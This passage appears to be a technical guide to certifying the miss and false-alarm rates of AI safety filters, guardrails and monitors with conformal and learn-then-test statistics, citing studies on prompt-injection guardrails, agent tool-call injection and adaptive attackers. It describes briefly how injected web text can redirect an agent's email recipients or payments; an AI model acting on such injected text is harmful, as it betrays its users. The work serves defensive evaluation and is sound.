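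It can also be enough when an overshoot does little harm and is easy to notice. If a false alarm only sends a request to a slower filter, a true rate of 1.9% instead of 1% nearly doubles the extra work from harmless requests, and the operator can see the load and adjust. A high miss rate is harder to notice, because nobody reviews the harmful requests that the filter lets through.

With between 19 and 58 harmful requests, an operator can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% on average, but not with 95% confidence. They may still use the threshold as a stopgap, but they should report the high-confidence figure beside the average. With 40 harmful requests, for example, the conformal rule allows one miss and gives an average miss rate of 4.9%, but the operator can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is at most 11.3%.

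## Learn-then-test for many thresholds, filters or risks

The umbrella algorithm lets an operator search every threshold of one filter without weakening the guarantee, but comparing separate filters does weaken it. Suppose an operator tests 20 filters on the same 60 harmful requests, and each filter has a true miss rate just above 5%. Each filter has a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 and passing the test for a 5% target. If the filters err independently, there is a 61% chance that at least one passes and the operator deploys a filter whose miss rate is above the target.

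*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives a similar example of an online retailer testing changes to its website. If 50 changes are all useless and each has a 1% chance of looking useful, the retailer has a 39.5% chance of adopting at least one. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a stricter standard for each comparison, which takes more examples.

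### Risks that move in one direction

Some searches avoid this problem. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) covers models that return a list of possible answers, such as the diagnoses that fit a brain scan. Leaving a stroke off the list might have a loss of 100, and leaving off "normal" a loss of 0.1. Adding answers to the list never increases the loss, just as lowering a filter's threshold never increases its misses.

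The method starts at the safest setting and relaxes it in steps, calculating an upper confidence bound on the average loss at each one. It stops just before the bound reaches α. As with the umbrella algorithm, the number of settings doesn't matter, because the bound has to hold only at the setting where the true average loss reaches α. For plain counts of errors, it gives the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm. Schirmer and colleagues used this method for their high-confidence thresholds.

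The method also works for losses that aren't yes-or-no, such as the share of harmful messages missed in a conversation, if the operator has a suitable bound. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is valid for any loss between 0 and 1, but it doesn't account for how much the losses vary. If every conversation had nearly the same loss, a few dozen conversations would be enough to estimate the average closely, but this bound would still leave a wide margin.

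Bates and colleagues recommend the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound for such losses. It works like a series of bets against a proposed average loss R. A gambler starts with one unit of money, which grows when a loss is below R and shrinks when a loss is above it. If the true average is R or more, the bets are fair at best, so the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The operator can therefore rule out any R for which the money reaches 20 units, and the bound is the smallest such R. The bets get larger when the losses vary little, which tightens the bound. Even when the exact binomial bound would work, this method needs only slightly more examples. With no losses, it certifies a 5% target from 63 examples, compared with 59 for the exact binomial.

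### Why the 2021 guidance asks for thousands

Bates and colleagues also give rough advice on how large the calibration set should be. They consider a set large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk, and they estimate the sizes from simulations at 90% confidence. The table compares their sizes with the minimum for a test with no errors. The last column gives a rough estimate of the size the 10% rule requires when each loss is a yes-or-no error.

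| Target rate | Minimum with no errors, 90% confidence | 2021 guidance | 10% rule for yes-or-no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | about 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 1% | 230 | a few thousand | about 18,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | about 10,000 | about 180,000 |

The minimum is enough to certify a filter that makes no errors on the calibration examples. The guidance is for an operator who wants an error rate close to the allowed limit. With 230 harmless examples and a 1% target, the operator must set the threshold above every harmless score. The filter's true false alarm rate then averages 0.4%, and it misses more harmful requests than it would at a 1% rate.

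The guidance seems to suit losses that vary less than yes-or-no errors do. When errors are rare, a yes-or-no loss is almost always 0 and occasionally 1, so its average is hard to estimate. If an operator counts false alarms against a 1% target, a few thousand examples should leave a margin well above 10% of the target.

### The learn-then-test procedure

Many searches have no safe direction. Filters from different vendors have no natural order, nor do the prompts that instruct a language model to act as a judge. Some error measures, such as the share of flags that are wrong, can rise and fall as the threshold moves. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, handle these cases by treating each setting as a separate hypothesis. A setting can be a threshold, a filter, a prompt or any combination of them. The operator:

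1. lists the settings before looking at the calibration set
2. assumes, for each setting, that its true error rate is above α
3. calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly α
4. compares the p-values with a limit strict enough that the chance of any bad setting passing is at most δ
5. chooses any setting that passes, or abstains if none does.

For a plain count, the p-value is the binomial sum used in the Clopper–Pearson bound, so a p-value of at most 5% means the same as a 95% bound at or below α. With a 5% target, three misses in 60 examples give a p-value of 65%, and no misses give 4.6%.

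In the last step, the operator can choose among the passing settings by any criterion, including results on the same calibration set. The guarantee covers all the passing settings at once, so it covers whichever one the operator picks. An operator who certifies miss rates can therefore choose the passing filter with the fewest false alarms. But the guarantee covers only the miss rate, and the chosen filter's observed false alarm rate is likely to be lower than its true rate.

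The MAPIE software library offers this kind of risk control for language-model guardrails, according to MAPIE's *How to control LLM risks?*

### What the correction costs

The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides δ equally among the settings. With 100 settings and δ = 5%, each has to pass at 0.05%. By the union bound, the chance that any bad setting passes is then at most 5%. The number of examples needed for a test with no errors becomes

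n ≥ ln(N/δ) / −ln(1 − α),

where N is the number of settings.

| Settings tested | Failure probability for each | Examples for a 5% target | Examples for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 104 | 528 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 149 | 757 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 194 | 986 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of settings adds 45 examples at 5% and 229 at 1%, which is a small increase for a large calibration set. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 20 thresholds for deciding which of a language model's answers to keep, using up to 6,572 labelled answers. Learn-then-test kept more answers than the paper's own method in 51 of 60 comparisons, even though the guarantee of the paper's method holds only on average.

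With a small calibration set, correcting for multiple thresholds can leave none of them certified. In the constructed example, a Bonferroni correction for the five thresholds would require a p-value of at most 1%. The lowest p-value is 4.6% for misses, at a threshold of 0.50, and 1.8% for false alarms, at 0.95. Neither passes, although the umbrella algorithm certifies a threshold for each type of error from the same data.

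The correction is often stricter than it needs to be. It allows for each setting having a separate chance of passing by luck, but neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same items, so they tend to pass or fail together.

An operator can avoid the correction by splitting the data, picking one setting on the first part and testing only that setting on the second. With 149 harmful examples and a 5% target, they could use 90 for picking and 59 for the test. This test allows no misses, and neither does testing 100 settings on all 149 examples with the correction. Without the split, any setting that catches all 149 passes. With it, a setting can pass despite missing some of the first 90, but the operator may pick one that fails the test when another would have passed.

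### Testing in a fixed order

If the operator can guess which settings are safest, they can test them in that order, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. The chance of passing even one setting whose true error rate is too high is then at most δ. Farzaneh and Simeone give the short proof. Because testing stops at the first failure, a bad setting can pass only if the first bad one in the order passes, and that one passes its single test with probability at most δ.

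In the constructed example, an operator limiting false alarms starts at a threshold of 0.95, where the p-value is 1.8%, and continues to 0.90, where it is 9.0% and the test fails, so only 0.95 passes. For misses, the operator starts at 0.50, which passes at 4.6%, and stops at 0.70, where the p-value is 19.2%. For a single filter, testing thresholds in a fixed order recovers the statistical power lost to the Bonferroni correction.

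The order of the tests can't be chosen using the data they are run on. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) set aside 30% of their calibration examples to choose it. Their monitor screens every input with a probe that needs little compute and sends some inputs to a more capable model, and they had 100 possible thresholds for deciding which ones to send. They used the 30% to discard thresholds that were worse than another on both cost and accuracy, then tested the rest on the remaining 70%. To cap the share of inputs sent to the more capable model, they began with the threshold that sent the fewest. To limit classification errors, which can rise or fall as the threshold increases, they began with the threshold that had made the fewest errors on the 30%. A poor order doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it can cause an early failure that stops the testing before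 it reaches good settings.

One remedy is to begin at several points and divide δ among them. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for a monitor that watches robots for signs of task failure. It tests 181 thresholds from 40 starting points with δ = 10%, so each walk is allowed a 0.25% failure probability, compared with 0.055% for each threshold under a Bonferroni correction over all 181. For a 5% target with no errors, using 40 starting points instead of Bonferroni reduces the minimum from 147 examples to 117.

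### Two limits on one setting

The robot monitor has to limit both false alarms and failures it doesn't catch early. A low threshold raises too many false alarms and a high one misses too many failures, so testing thresholds in order from either end is likely to stop at once. Starting from several points spread along the scale can reveal a usable range in the middle.

Angelopoulos and colleagues test two limits by taking the larger of the two p-values. If at least one true rate exceeds its limit, the test for that rate passes with probability at most δ, so both tests pass with probability at most δ.

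For one threshold fixed in advance, this means the operator doesn't have to divide the 5% failure probability between the two errors. They can have 95% confidence in both limits after 59 harmful and 299 harmless requests with no errors, instead of the 72 and 368 that an equal split requires. This holds only if the operator claims both limits or neither. Being able to claim one limit when the other fails still requires dividing the 5%.

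The operator can search all the thresholds of one filter by running the umbrella algorithm once for each type of error, at 2.5% each, and using any threshold that both runs allow. This takes at least 72 harmful and 368 harmless requests, however many thresholds there are. A Bonferroni correction over 100 thresholds would raise these minimums to 149 and 757.

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses order to set thresholds for several filters in a row. A response goes through the filters by priority, and the first one whose threshold it exceeds determines the action, such as refusing or adding a warning. Each action has its own loss limit. Raising a filter's threshold can only reduce how often its action occurs, so the method can set the thresholds one at a time, without correcting for every combination. The tradeoff is that its guarantee holds only on average.

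### More data or a better filter

When no setting passes, the operator needs to know whether more examples would help. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) examines this question using 5,037 hospital alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. Experts had judged 71% of the alarms false. A model estimates the chance that each alarm is genuine, and a policy silences it, keeps it or refers it for review. The aim is to silence as many false alarms as possible while ensuring, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of the silenced alarms are genuine.

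The share of silenced alarms that are genuine can rise or fall as a policy silences more alarms, because both the number of genuine alarms silenced and the total silenced change. Limiting this share is different from limiting the share of genuine alarms that are silenced. Under the 5% limit, the certified policies silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms in the evaluation data, or 2.4%. Under a 10% limit they silenced 690, or 16%, because they silenced far more alarms overall. An operator who cares about missed emergencies would need to limit the share of genuine alarms silenced directly.

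The original plan combined 59 thresholds on the model's estimate with 15 on a second score for signal reliability, giving 885 policies. With a Bonferroni correction, a policy has to silence at least 191 calibration alarms, all of them false, to pass at 5%. With only the 59 thresholds, 138 would be enough.

Syed and Yasaei trained the model 15 times, with different data splits and random seeds. In the stricter of two analyses, they picked each policy on one part of the calibration data and tested it again on another. The 885 policies led to a certificate in only 1 of the 15 runs. A plain list of 30 thresholds did so in 7 runs, a list of 59 in 6 runs, and a list of three in 1 run. A long list makes each test stricter, and a very short one may not contain a good policy.

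They then used the first part of the data to choose the list as well, which raised the count to 8. This is valid because the final test covers a single policy and uses only alarms that played no part in choosing it. But they devised the rule after seeing the original list do badly, and the rule beat the best fixed list by only one run.

Testing in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious threshold, did worse. In 15 of 18 runs across two versions of the experiment, that threshold silenced no alarms. With none to count, the upper bound was 100%, and the test stopped at the first step. A setting can fail for lack of data as well as for being unsafe, so the order should account for both.

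Skipping the correction would have been worse still. With the 59 thresholds and all the calibration data, Syed and Yasaei compared three ways of choosing a policy under the 5% limit:

| Rule | Runs with a policy | Of those, runs above 5% on evaluation data | False alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate within 5% | 15 | 10 | 82.8% |
| Exact bound, no correction | 14 | 3 | 71.7% |
| Exact bound with Bonferroni correction | 14 | 0 | 57.3% |

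The runs share one dataset, so these counts are only a rough guide to how often each rule fails.

To separate a shortage of data from a weak model, Syed and Yasaei estimated how many calibration alarms each limit would need before every run had a policy that passed:

| Limit on genuine alarms among those silenced | With 885 policies | With 59 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 500 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
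| 2% | more than 8,000 | more than 8,000 |
| 1% | more than 8,000 | never |

The calibration set had about 1,555 alarms. Most failures at 5% and 2% seemed to come from too little data, since the observed rates were within the limit and only the bounds were above it. At 1% with the 59 policies, the observed rate was already too high at the smallest useful sample, so more labelling would not help. These are projections from the observed scores, and a fresh sample might need more data.

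A better model can also reduce the number of labels needed. On the benchmark's official data split, another version of the model separated the alarms somewhat better. By the same projection, it would need 800 alarms instead of 4,000 for the 5% limit with 885 policies, although this estimate is based on three runs.

The operator in the constructed example can make the same diagnosis. At a threshold of 0.90, the observed false alarm rate is 0.3% and the bound is 1.2%, so the operator could probably certify a 1% limit with a larger set of harmless requests. At 0.80, if the true rates equal the observed ones, the operator is unlikely to certify both limits with any number of examples. To certify both at one threshold, the operator would need a filter that separates the two classes better.

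### Certified prompts for a guardrail

Jawad and colleagues apply learn-then-test to a guardrail with no threshold. A general-purpose language model reads each input and answers with one word, to block or allow it, so only the prompt that instructs it can be adjusted. They aim to let through as many legitimate inputs as possible while limiting, with 90% confidence, the share of attacks the guardrail misses.

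The first method generates 20 candidate prompts using only training data, then tests each one on a separate certification set. With δ = 10%, each prompt must pass its test at the 0.5% level (10% divided by 20). The method picks the passing prompt that allows the most legitimate inputs, and abstains if none passes.

They tested it on two collections of prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model. BIPIA contains attacks hidden in documents and other outside content, and its certification set had 903 attacks. Deepset contains direct attacks by the user, and its certification set had 149. The two collections, two judge models and three limits (10%, 20% and 30%) made twelve settings.

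The method found no certifiable prompt in four of the twelve. Three of the four were at the 10% limit. The number of misses that a prompt can make and still pass at 10% helps explain them:

| Attacks in the certification set | Misses allowed for one prompt | Misses allowed for each of 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 149 (Deepset) | 9 (6.0%) | 5 (3.4%) |
| 903 (BIPIA) | 78 (8.6%) | 67 (7.4%) |

On Deepset, a prompt that truly missed 5% of attacks would pass only 24% of the time. Neither judge had a certified prompt there at 10%, perhaps mainly because the dataset has too few attacks. On BIPIA, a prompt with the same miss rate would almost certainly pass, but the newer judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had no certified prompt at 10% or 20%, so the 20 candidate prompts were probably not good enough.

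In the eight settings with a certificate, the share of attacks missed on a separate test set stayed within the limit. On BIPIA with a 10% limit, the prompt chosen for the older judge (GPT-4o mini) missed 6% of attacks and allowed 84% of legitimate inputs. The starting prompt missed 60% and allowed 90%.

The method's guarantee is much weaker for legitimate inputs. Jawad and colleagues prove that the chosen prompt is close to the best of those that pass, but the margin in their formula is wide. At 90% confidence, it is about 12 percentage points on BIPIA, with 897 legitimate certification examples, and 22 points on Deepset, with 248.

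### Reusing the calibration set during a search

An operator whose filter fails will want to improve it and try again. If they retest on the same examples, they break the first rule of learn-then-test, because the new filter wasn't on the list. They used the earlier results to change the filter, so it may do well on those examples by luck. Fresh examples solve the problem, but harmful ones may be scarce.

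The second method from Jawad and colleagues allows some reuse. It searches for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a language model rewrites one passing prompt to allow more legitimate inputs, and one failing prompt to catch more attacks. The rewriter sees only training examples. A procedure called Guess-and-Check, a form of "reusable holdout", controls what the search learns from the certification set:

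1. It calculates an upper bound on the miss rate from the training attacks. If this is above the limit, it rejects the prompt without consulting the certification set.
2. Otherwise, it calculates a bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, it returns the training bound, and the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, it returns a rounded estimate based on the certification set and charges the search for a failure.

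The search stops when it can no longer get a valid rounded estimate. It receives so little information about the certification results that it can hardly fit them.

The drawback of this protection is that every check and every failure makes later checks stricter. By the published formula, the 20th check has a failure probability of about 0.01% even if no earlier check has failed, compared with 0.5% for each of the 20 prompts in the first method. A small training set also limits the number of checks. Deepset had only 58 training attacks, enough for about four checks at the 10% limit, even if the prompts miss none of those attacks.

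The adaptive search still found a certified prompt in all twelve settings, and all twelve stayed within their limits on the test set. It succeeded partly by choosing very cautious prompts. For GPT-4o mini on BIPIA with a 10% limit, its prompt missed 2% of attacks but allowed only 58% of legitimate inputs, compared with 84% for the fixed list. With a 30% limit, its prompt allowed 86%. An operator whose fixed list contains a passing prompt may therefore do better to use that prompt, and keep the adaptive search for when no prompt on the list passes.

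To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues split the BIPIA data 50 times and ran a 10-round search on each split, with about 360 attacks for certification. With a 20% limit on missed attacks, the search abstained once, and the other 49 prompts stayed within the limit on test data, missing 9% of attacks on average. With a 30% limit, all 50 prompts stayed within it and missed 15% on average. The guarantee would have allowed about five failures in 50. There were none, and the average miss rates were around half the limit, which suggests that the method is quite conservative. But all the splits come from the same pool of examples, so the test doesn't show how the prompts would do against new kinds of attack.

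The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying. Jawad and colleagues took 30 BIPIA attacks, allowed up to 100 altered versions of each, and counted an attack as successful if the guardrail let any version through. A prompt from an ordinary optimiser, which doesn't limit misses, let through 80% of the attacks. The prompt certified at 10% let through at most 7%, or two of the 30. With only 30 attacks, though, the 95% upper bound on the certified prompt's rate is about 20%.

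## When a calibration set holds less evidence than its size suggests

The binomial bounds assume that each example is a separate draw from the population named in the claim and is correctly labeled. When either assumption fails, a calibration set can provide less evidence than its size suggests. Jawad and colleagues counted each of their 30 attacks once, although they tried up to 100 altered versions of each. Counting every version would have given them up to 3,000 examples without adding any new attacks.

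### Related examples

Many calibration sets contain families of related examples, such as paraphrases of one attack or turns of one conversation. If a filter misses one paraphrase, it will probably miss others. The design effect is the factor by which such families increase the variance of an observed rate. For families of equal size m, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as

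1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the correlation between errors in the same family. It is 0 if missing one version doesn't change the chance of missing the others, and 1 if the filter always misses either the whole family or none of it. The effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the design effect.

Suppose a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, devises 30 attacks and writes ten versions of each. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 examples are worth about 55 independent ones. That is too few to certify a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, even if the filter catches all 300. Writing more versions hardly helps:

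| Versions of each attack | Examples | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 150 | 50 |
| 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 59 |

The effective size cannot exceed 30/0.5, or 60. The red team could reach 60 by devising 30 more attacks and writing one version of each.

A correlation of 0.5 is high but realistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for related questions, on three language model tests. The last two columns below are approximate because they are derived from the published ratios and treat the groups as equal in size.

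| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.5 |
| MGSM (maths problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 0.1 |

DROP and RACE-H have the same structure but very different correlations, so an operator can't safely borrow a value of ρ from another dataset. They may not be able to estimate it from their own data either. If the filter makes no errors, the data contain no information about whether errors cluster, and the clustered and ordinary standard errors are both zero. The design effect also describes only the spread of the observed rate, while an exact bound depends on the probability of each possible count.

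Counting attack families is safer than counting individual examples. If the filter misses none of 30 families, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%, and certifying 5% takes 59 families without a miss. If the filter catches some versions of an attack and misses others, the operator needs a rule for scoring the family. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* suggests two for agent tasks that contain several related fields. The operator can keep one randomly chosen example from each family, which bounds the miss rate for a single request, or count the family as an error if the filter fails on any member. The second rule is stricter because it bounds the chance that at least one version of an attack gets through, and that chance depends on how many versions the red team wrote.

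The operator also has to keep each family together when dividing the data. If one paraphrase is in the training set and another is in the calibration set, the filter has in effect already been trained on the second. Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in the test set of a published refusal dataset also appeared in its training set, and reported results separately for the 762 that did not.

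### Conformal methods for grouped data

Keeping one example per family wastes the rest. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use every example but give each family the same total weight. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, assumes that the families are exchangeable with one another and that the examples within each family are exchangeable too. To limit misses with K families, the operator:

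1. works out the share of each family that the filter misses at a given threshold
2. adds up the shares, and adds 1 for an imaginary family that the filter misses completely
3. divides the total by K + 1
4. uses the highest threshold at which the result is at most α.

With 30 families and a 5% target, the shares can total at most 0.05 × 31 − 1, or 0.55. If each family has ten versions, the filter can miss five of the 300 examples. The ordinary conformal rule, which treats all 300 as exchangeable, would allow 14 misses.

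The method needs at least 19 families for a 5% target, however many examples each contains. Like those of other conformal methods, its guarantee holds only on average, and it covers one request from a new family. Every family counts equally, so an attack that thousands of people copy affects the threshold no more than one that a single person tried.

Sometimes the operator already has a few examples from the new family, such as the first messages of an attack campaign. The original method can't use them. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) use half of these examples to adapt the scores to the new group and the rest for calibration. To do this, they treat the new group as if it will grow to the size of a randomly chosen earlier group, and they remove that earlier group from the calibration data. The guarantee requires group size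 to be unrelated to how the group behaves. Red-team data may well violate that condition, because testers have a reason to write more versions of the attacks that work.

### Categories hidden by a pooled rate

A limit on the pooled miss rate lets a filter fail badly on a small category. If a category makes up a share p of harmful requests and the pooled limit is α, the filter's miss rate on that category can be as high as α/p. For example, a filter that misses every request in a category making up 4% of harmful requests, and nothing else, has a pooled miss rate of 4%, which meets a 5% limit. Using a larger calibration set would not change that.

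*Beyond Aggregate Risk* studies this problem in AI agents that call tools. A call to send an email has several fields, and text hidden in a web page might legitimately affect the body but should never determine the recipient. The paper groups fields by role and counts a field as violated when untrusted text changes it against the user's wishes. The "target" role, which includes recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of fields in its tests. If violations that get through were limited to 1% of all fields, the limit would allow a rate as high as about 8% among target fields.

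To guarantee a violation rate of at most α for a role that makes up a share p of the fields, a pooled certificate must bound the overall rate at α × p. Here that bound is 1% × 12%, or 0.12%, which takes about 2,500 fields with no violations let through. About 300 of those would be target fields, which would be enough to certify the 1% limit on their own. Pooling therefore saves no labels, and the pooled certificate is harder to get because violations in other roles also count against it.

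On InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents, a method with a pooled limit of 10% let through violations in 2.9% of fields overall, but in every target field under attack. Setting a threshold for each role prevents this. With a 1% limit on target fields, the role-specific method averaged violation rates between 0.0% and 0.3% across six language models, while single-threshold methods either reached as much as 21.2% or blocked nearly all useful work. Those figures come from a diagnostic detector that had access to the attacker's intended text, which a real detector wouldn't have.

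Separate thresholds also made the agents less useful. Agents completed 35.1% of tasks without any defence. With a detector that an operator could deploy, they completed 27.4% with a pooled threshold and 9.9% with separate thresholds. The rate with separate thresholds rose to 25.2% if the system replaced a suspicious value with a trusted one instead of rejecting the call. These rates are estimates from recorded runs, so they don't account for how an agent might have worked around a rejected call.

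False alarms can concentrate in one category too. One of Gao's monitors raised false alarms on 2 of 75 safe cases, or 2.7%, against a target of 5%. Both were among the 14 safe cases from the messaging program Slack, a rate of 14.3%. With so few cases, a true rate of 5% would still produce two or more alarms about 15% of the time. This is a reason to collect more Slack cases, but it doesn't establish that the rate there is above the target.

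To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests in a category, you need at least 59 harmful examples from that category. Ten categories therefore need at least 590, or 1,040 for 95% confidence that all ten limits hold together. The constructed example has 60 harmful requests, enough for one category. If it had six in each of ten categories, catching all six in a category would show with 95% confidence only that the filter misses at most 39% of such requests.

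When a category is too rare to certify on its own, the operator can merge it with similar ones before looking at the results. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* pooled credentials, such as passwords, with targets and commands. All six models together produced only about 91 credential fields, enough to support a limit of about 3% but not 1%. The paper certified the merged group at 1%. No credential violations got through in its tests, but the paper reports this as an observation, not as a certificate for credentials alone.

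### Finding rare harms

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an operator who labels random traffic must read about 59,000 requests to find 59 harmful ones, and 299,000 to find 299. At a minute per request, 299,000 labels take nearly 5,000 hours. Because the number found varies by chance, the operator would need about 328,000 labels to have a 95% chance of finding at least 299.

Enriched sampling reduces this work by drawing examples from where harmful requests are more common. The simplest approach is to label only requests that the filter scores highly, but this is useless for measuring misses because the operator would never see the low-scoring harmful requests that the filter misses.

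Labelling the unflagged requests as well brings back most of the labelling work. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and the filter flags 10,000 requests. For the filter to miss at most 5% of the harmful requests, at most 50 can be among the 990,000 unflagged requests, or about one in 20,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 59,000 random labels from the unflagged requests, with no harmful request among them. The operator would have needed about as many labels to find 59 harmful requests in random traffic.

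A second detector that works differently, such as keyword rules or user reports, can help if it finds harmful requests that the filter misses. The operator might label everything the second detector flags and one in 100 of the remaining requests. Each harmful request found among the remaining ones represents about 100 in the estimate, so finding just one can change the estimate a lot. The ordinary binomial bound doesn't apply to these weighted counts, but the operator can bound each part separately and add the results. If the operator skips the remaining requests, the claim covers only harmful requests that the second detector would find.

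An enriched sample also needs a measure that doesn't depend on how common attacks are. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* mainly reports violations as a share of all fields, in tests where attackers had targeted 85% to 94% of the target fields. If a filter lets through half of all attacks, this share is 45% when 90% of fields are under attack and 0.05% when one in 1,000 is. The paper therefore also gives a version of its guarantee for attacked fields alone. For a request filter, the corresponding measure is the miss rate.

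Red-team data provide harmful examples without a search through traffic, but a miss rate measured on them applies to the kinds of attacks that the team writes rather than to all harmful requests. These attacks may be harder to catch than ordinary misuse, which would make the measured miss rate too high, but attackers may also have methods that the team never tried. The number of independent examples may be closer to the number of attack ideas, or even the number of testers, than to the number of prompts.

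### Synthetic examples

Synthetic data is an easy way to fill rare categories, because a language model can write thousands of harmful requests in an afternoon. But a calibration set made this way supports claims only about the requests that this model writes from these instructions. If the model rewrites each of 30 real requests 100 times, the 3,000 results still form only 30 families of related requests.

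Synthetic examples may also belong to the wrong class. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) audits methods that generate extra examples of a rare class, such as fraudulent card payments. On card-fraud data, a standard check for invalid examples undercounted them, and the undercount grew as fraud became rarer. The audit found that up to 88% of the rare-class examples kept by SMOTEFUNA, a generator that keeps only examples that pass this check, belonged to the common class.

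Such methods differ from having a language model write the prompts, so the 88% may not apply there. But a model asked for a harmful prompt can easily write one that only sounds dangerous, and a filter that correctly passes it will appear to have missed a harmful one. If the model instead writes blunt, typical requests, the filter will catch more of them than it would of real ones.

An operator can safely use synthetic examples to train the filter, or to choose a threshold that they then test on real requests. For that test, 59 real harmful requests are still enough for a 5% limit if the filter catches them all. Poor synthetic data can only make the filter less likely to pass.

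### Wrong labels

Labelling mistakes can add errors to the count or remove them:

| Mistake | If the filter flags the request | If the filter passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request labelled harmless | Adds a false alarm | Hides a miss |
| Harmless request labelled harmful | Hides a false alarm | Adds a miss |

When a filter is good, most of its apparent errors come from wrong labels. Suppose the labels in the constructed example are wrong for 4 of the 400 "harmless" requests and 3 of the 60 "harmful" ones. A perfect filter would appear to make four false alarms and three misses. The 95% upper bounds on its false alarm and miss rates would be 2.3% and 12.4%, more than twice the 1% and 5% targets.

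More examples won't fix this if the labels stay equally poor. If a share ε of the requests labelled harmful are really harmless, and the mistakes are otherwise random, the expected observed miss rate is

(1 − ε) × true miss rate + ε × (1 − false alarm rate).

For a perfect filter, the observed miss rate settles at the label error rate, ε. If 5% of the labels are wrong, that rate is 5%, so the operator can't expect to certify a 5% limit, however many examples they use. With 2% label errors, a perfect filter looks like one that misses 2% of harmful requests. It needs 234 examples for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% limit, whereas with correct labels it would be certain to pass with 59.

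Rechecking only the apparent errors removes the added errors but leaves the hidden ones, so the corrected rates are likely to be too low. Reviewers should recheck all the examples, or a random sample of them, without seeing the filter's decisions.

The hidden errors matter most when the labeller and the filter make the same mistakes. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and a related model used as the labeller marks those same requests harmless. They are then not counted as harmful, so the filter appears to miss nothing.

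### Adjusting the umbrella algorithm for label errors

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies the umbrella algorithm when some labels are wrong at random. The algorithm still keeps the error rate it controls below the target, but it becomes far too conservative. The paper cites estimates from 1998 that about 5% of labels in real databases are incorrect.

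One of their examples uses the same score distributions as the earlier comparison by Tong and colleagues, with harmless scores centred on 0 and harmful scores on 2. In each class, 15% of the labels are wrong. A threshold of 2.52 gives an apparent false alarm rate of 5%, but the true rate is 0.6%, and the filter misses 70% of harmful requests. With correct labels, a 5% limit would put the threshold at 1.64, and the filter would miss 36% of harmful requests.

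The adjustment estimates how many of the apparent false alarms come from wrong labels. Let c₀ be the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong and c₁ the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong. At any threshold, wrong labels raise the apparent false alarm rate by

c₀ / (1 − c₀ − c₁) × (share of "harmful" requests flagged − share of "harmless" requests flagged).

In the example, the filter flags 25.7% of the requests labelled harmful and 5.0% of those labelled harmless, a difference of 20.7 percentage points. The excess is 0.15/0.70 of that difference, or 4.4 points, and subtracting it from 5.0% leaves the true rate of 0.6%. The adjusted algorithm subtracts an estimate of this excess, so it can use a lower threshold.

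The operator has to supply the two label error rates. If these estimates are too high, the algorithm subtracts too much and the true false alarm rate can exceed the target. Yao and colleagues found that even estimates that were right on average failed to preserve the high-confidence guarantee. They recommend deliberately underestimating the rates, which keeps the guarantee but makes the threshold somewhat too cautious. The method also assumes that mislabelled requests are typical of their true class, but people probably mislabel borderline requests more often than obvious ones.

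### A few human labels and many from a model

Model labels cost less than human labels, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that error rates estimated from model labels alone are generally biased. Several recent methods use a small set of human labels to correct a much larger set of model labels.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a language model's failure rate is below a limit α when another model judges the answers. If the judge recognises a share TPR of real failures and wrongly reports a share FPR of good answers as failures, a true failure rate of α appears as

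FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a true failure rate of 5% appears as 9.25%, and a true rate of zero appears as 5%. The method estimates the TPR and FPR from answers that people and the judge have both labelled. It then requires the judge's reported failure rate to fall below the converted limit by a margin that allows for uncertainty in both sets.

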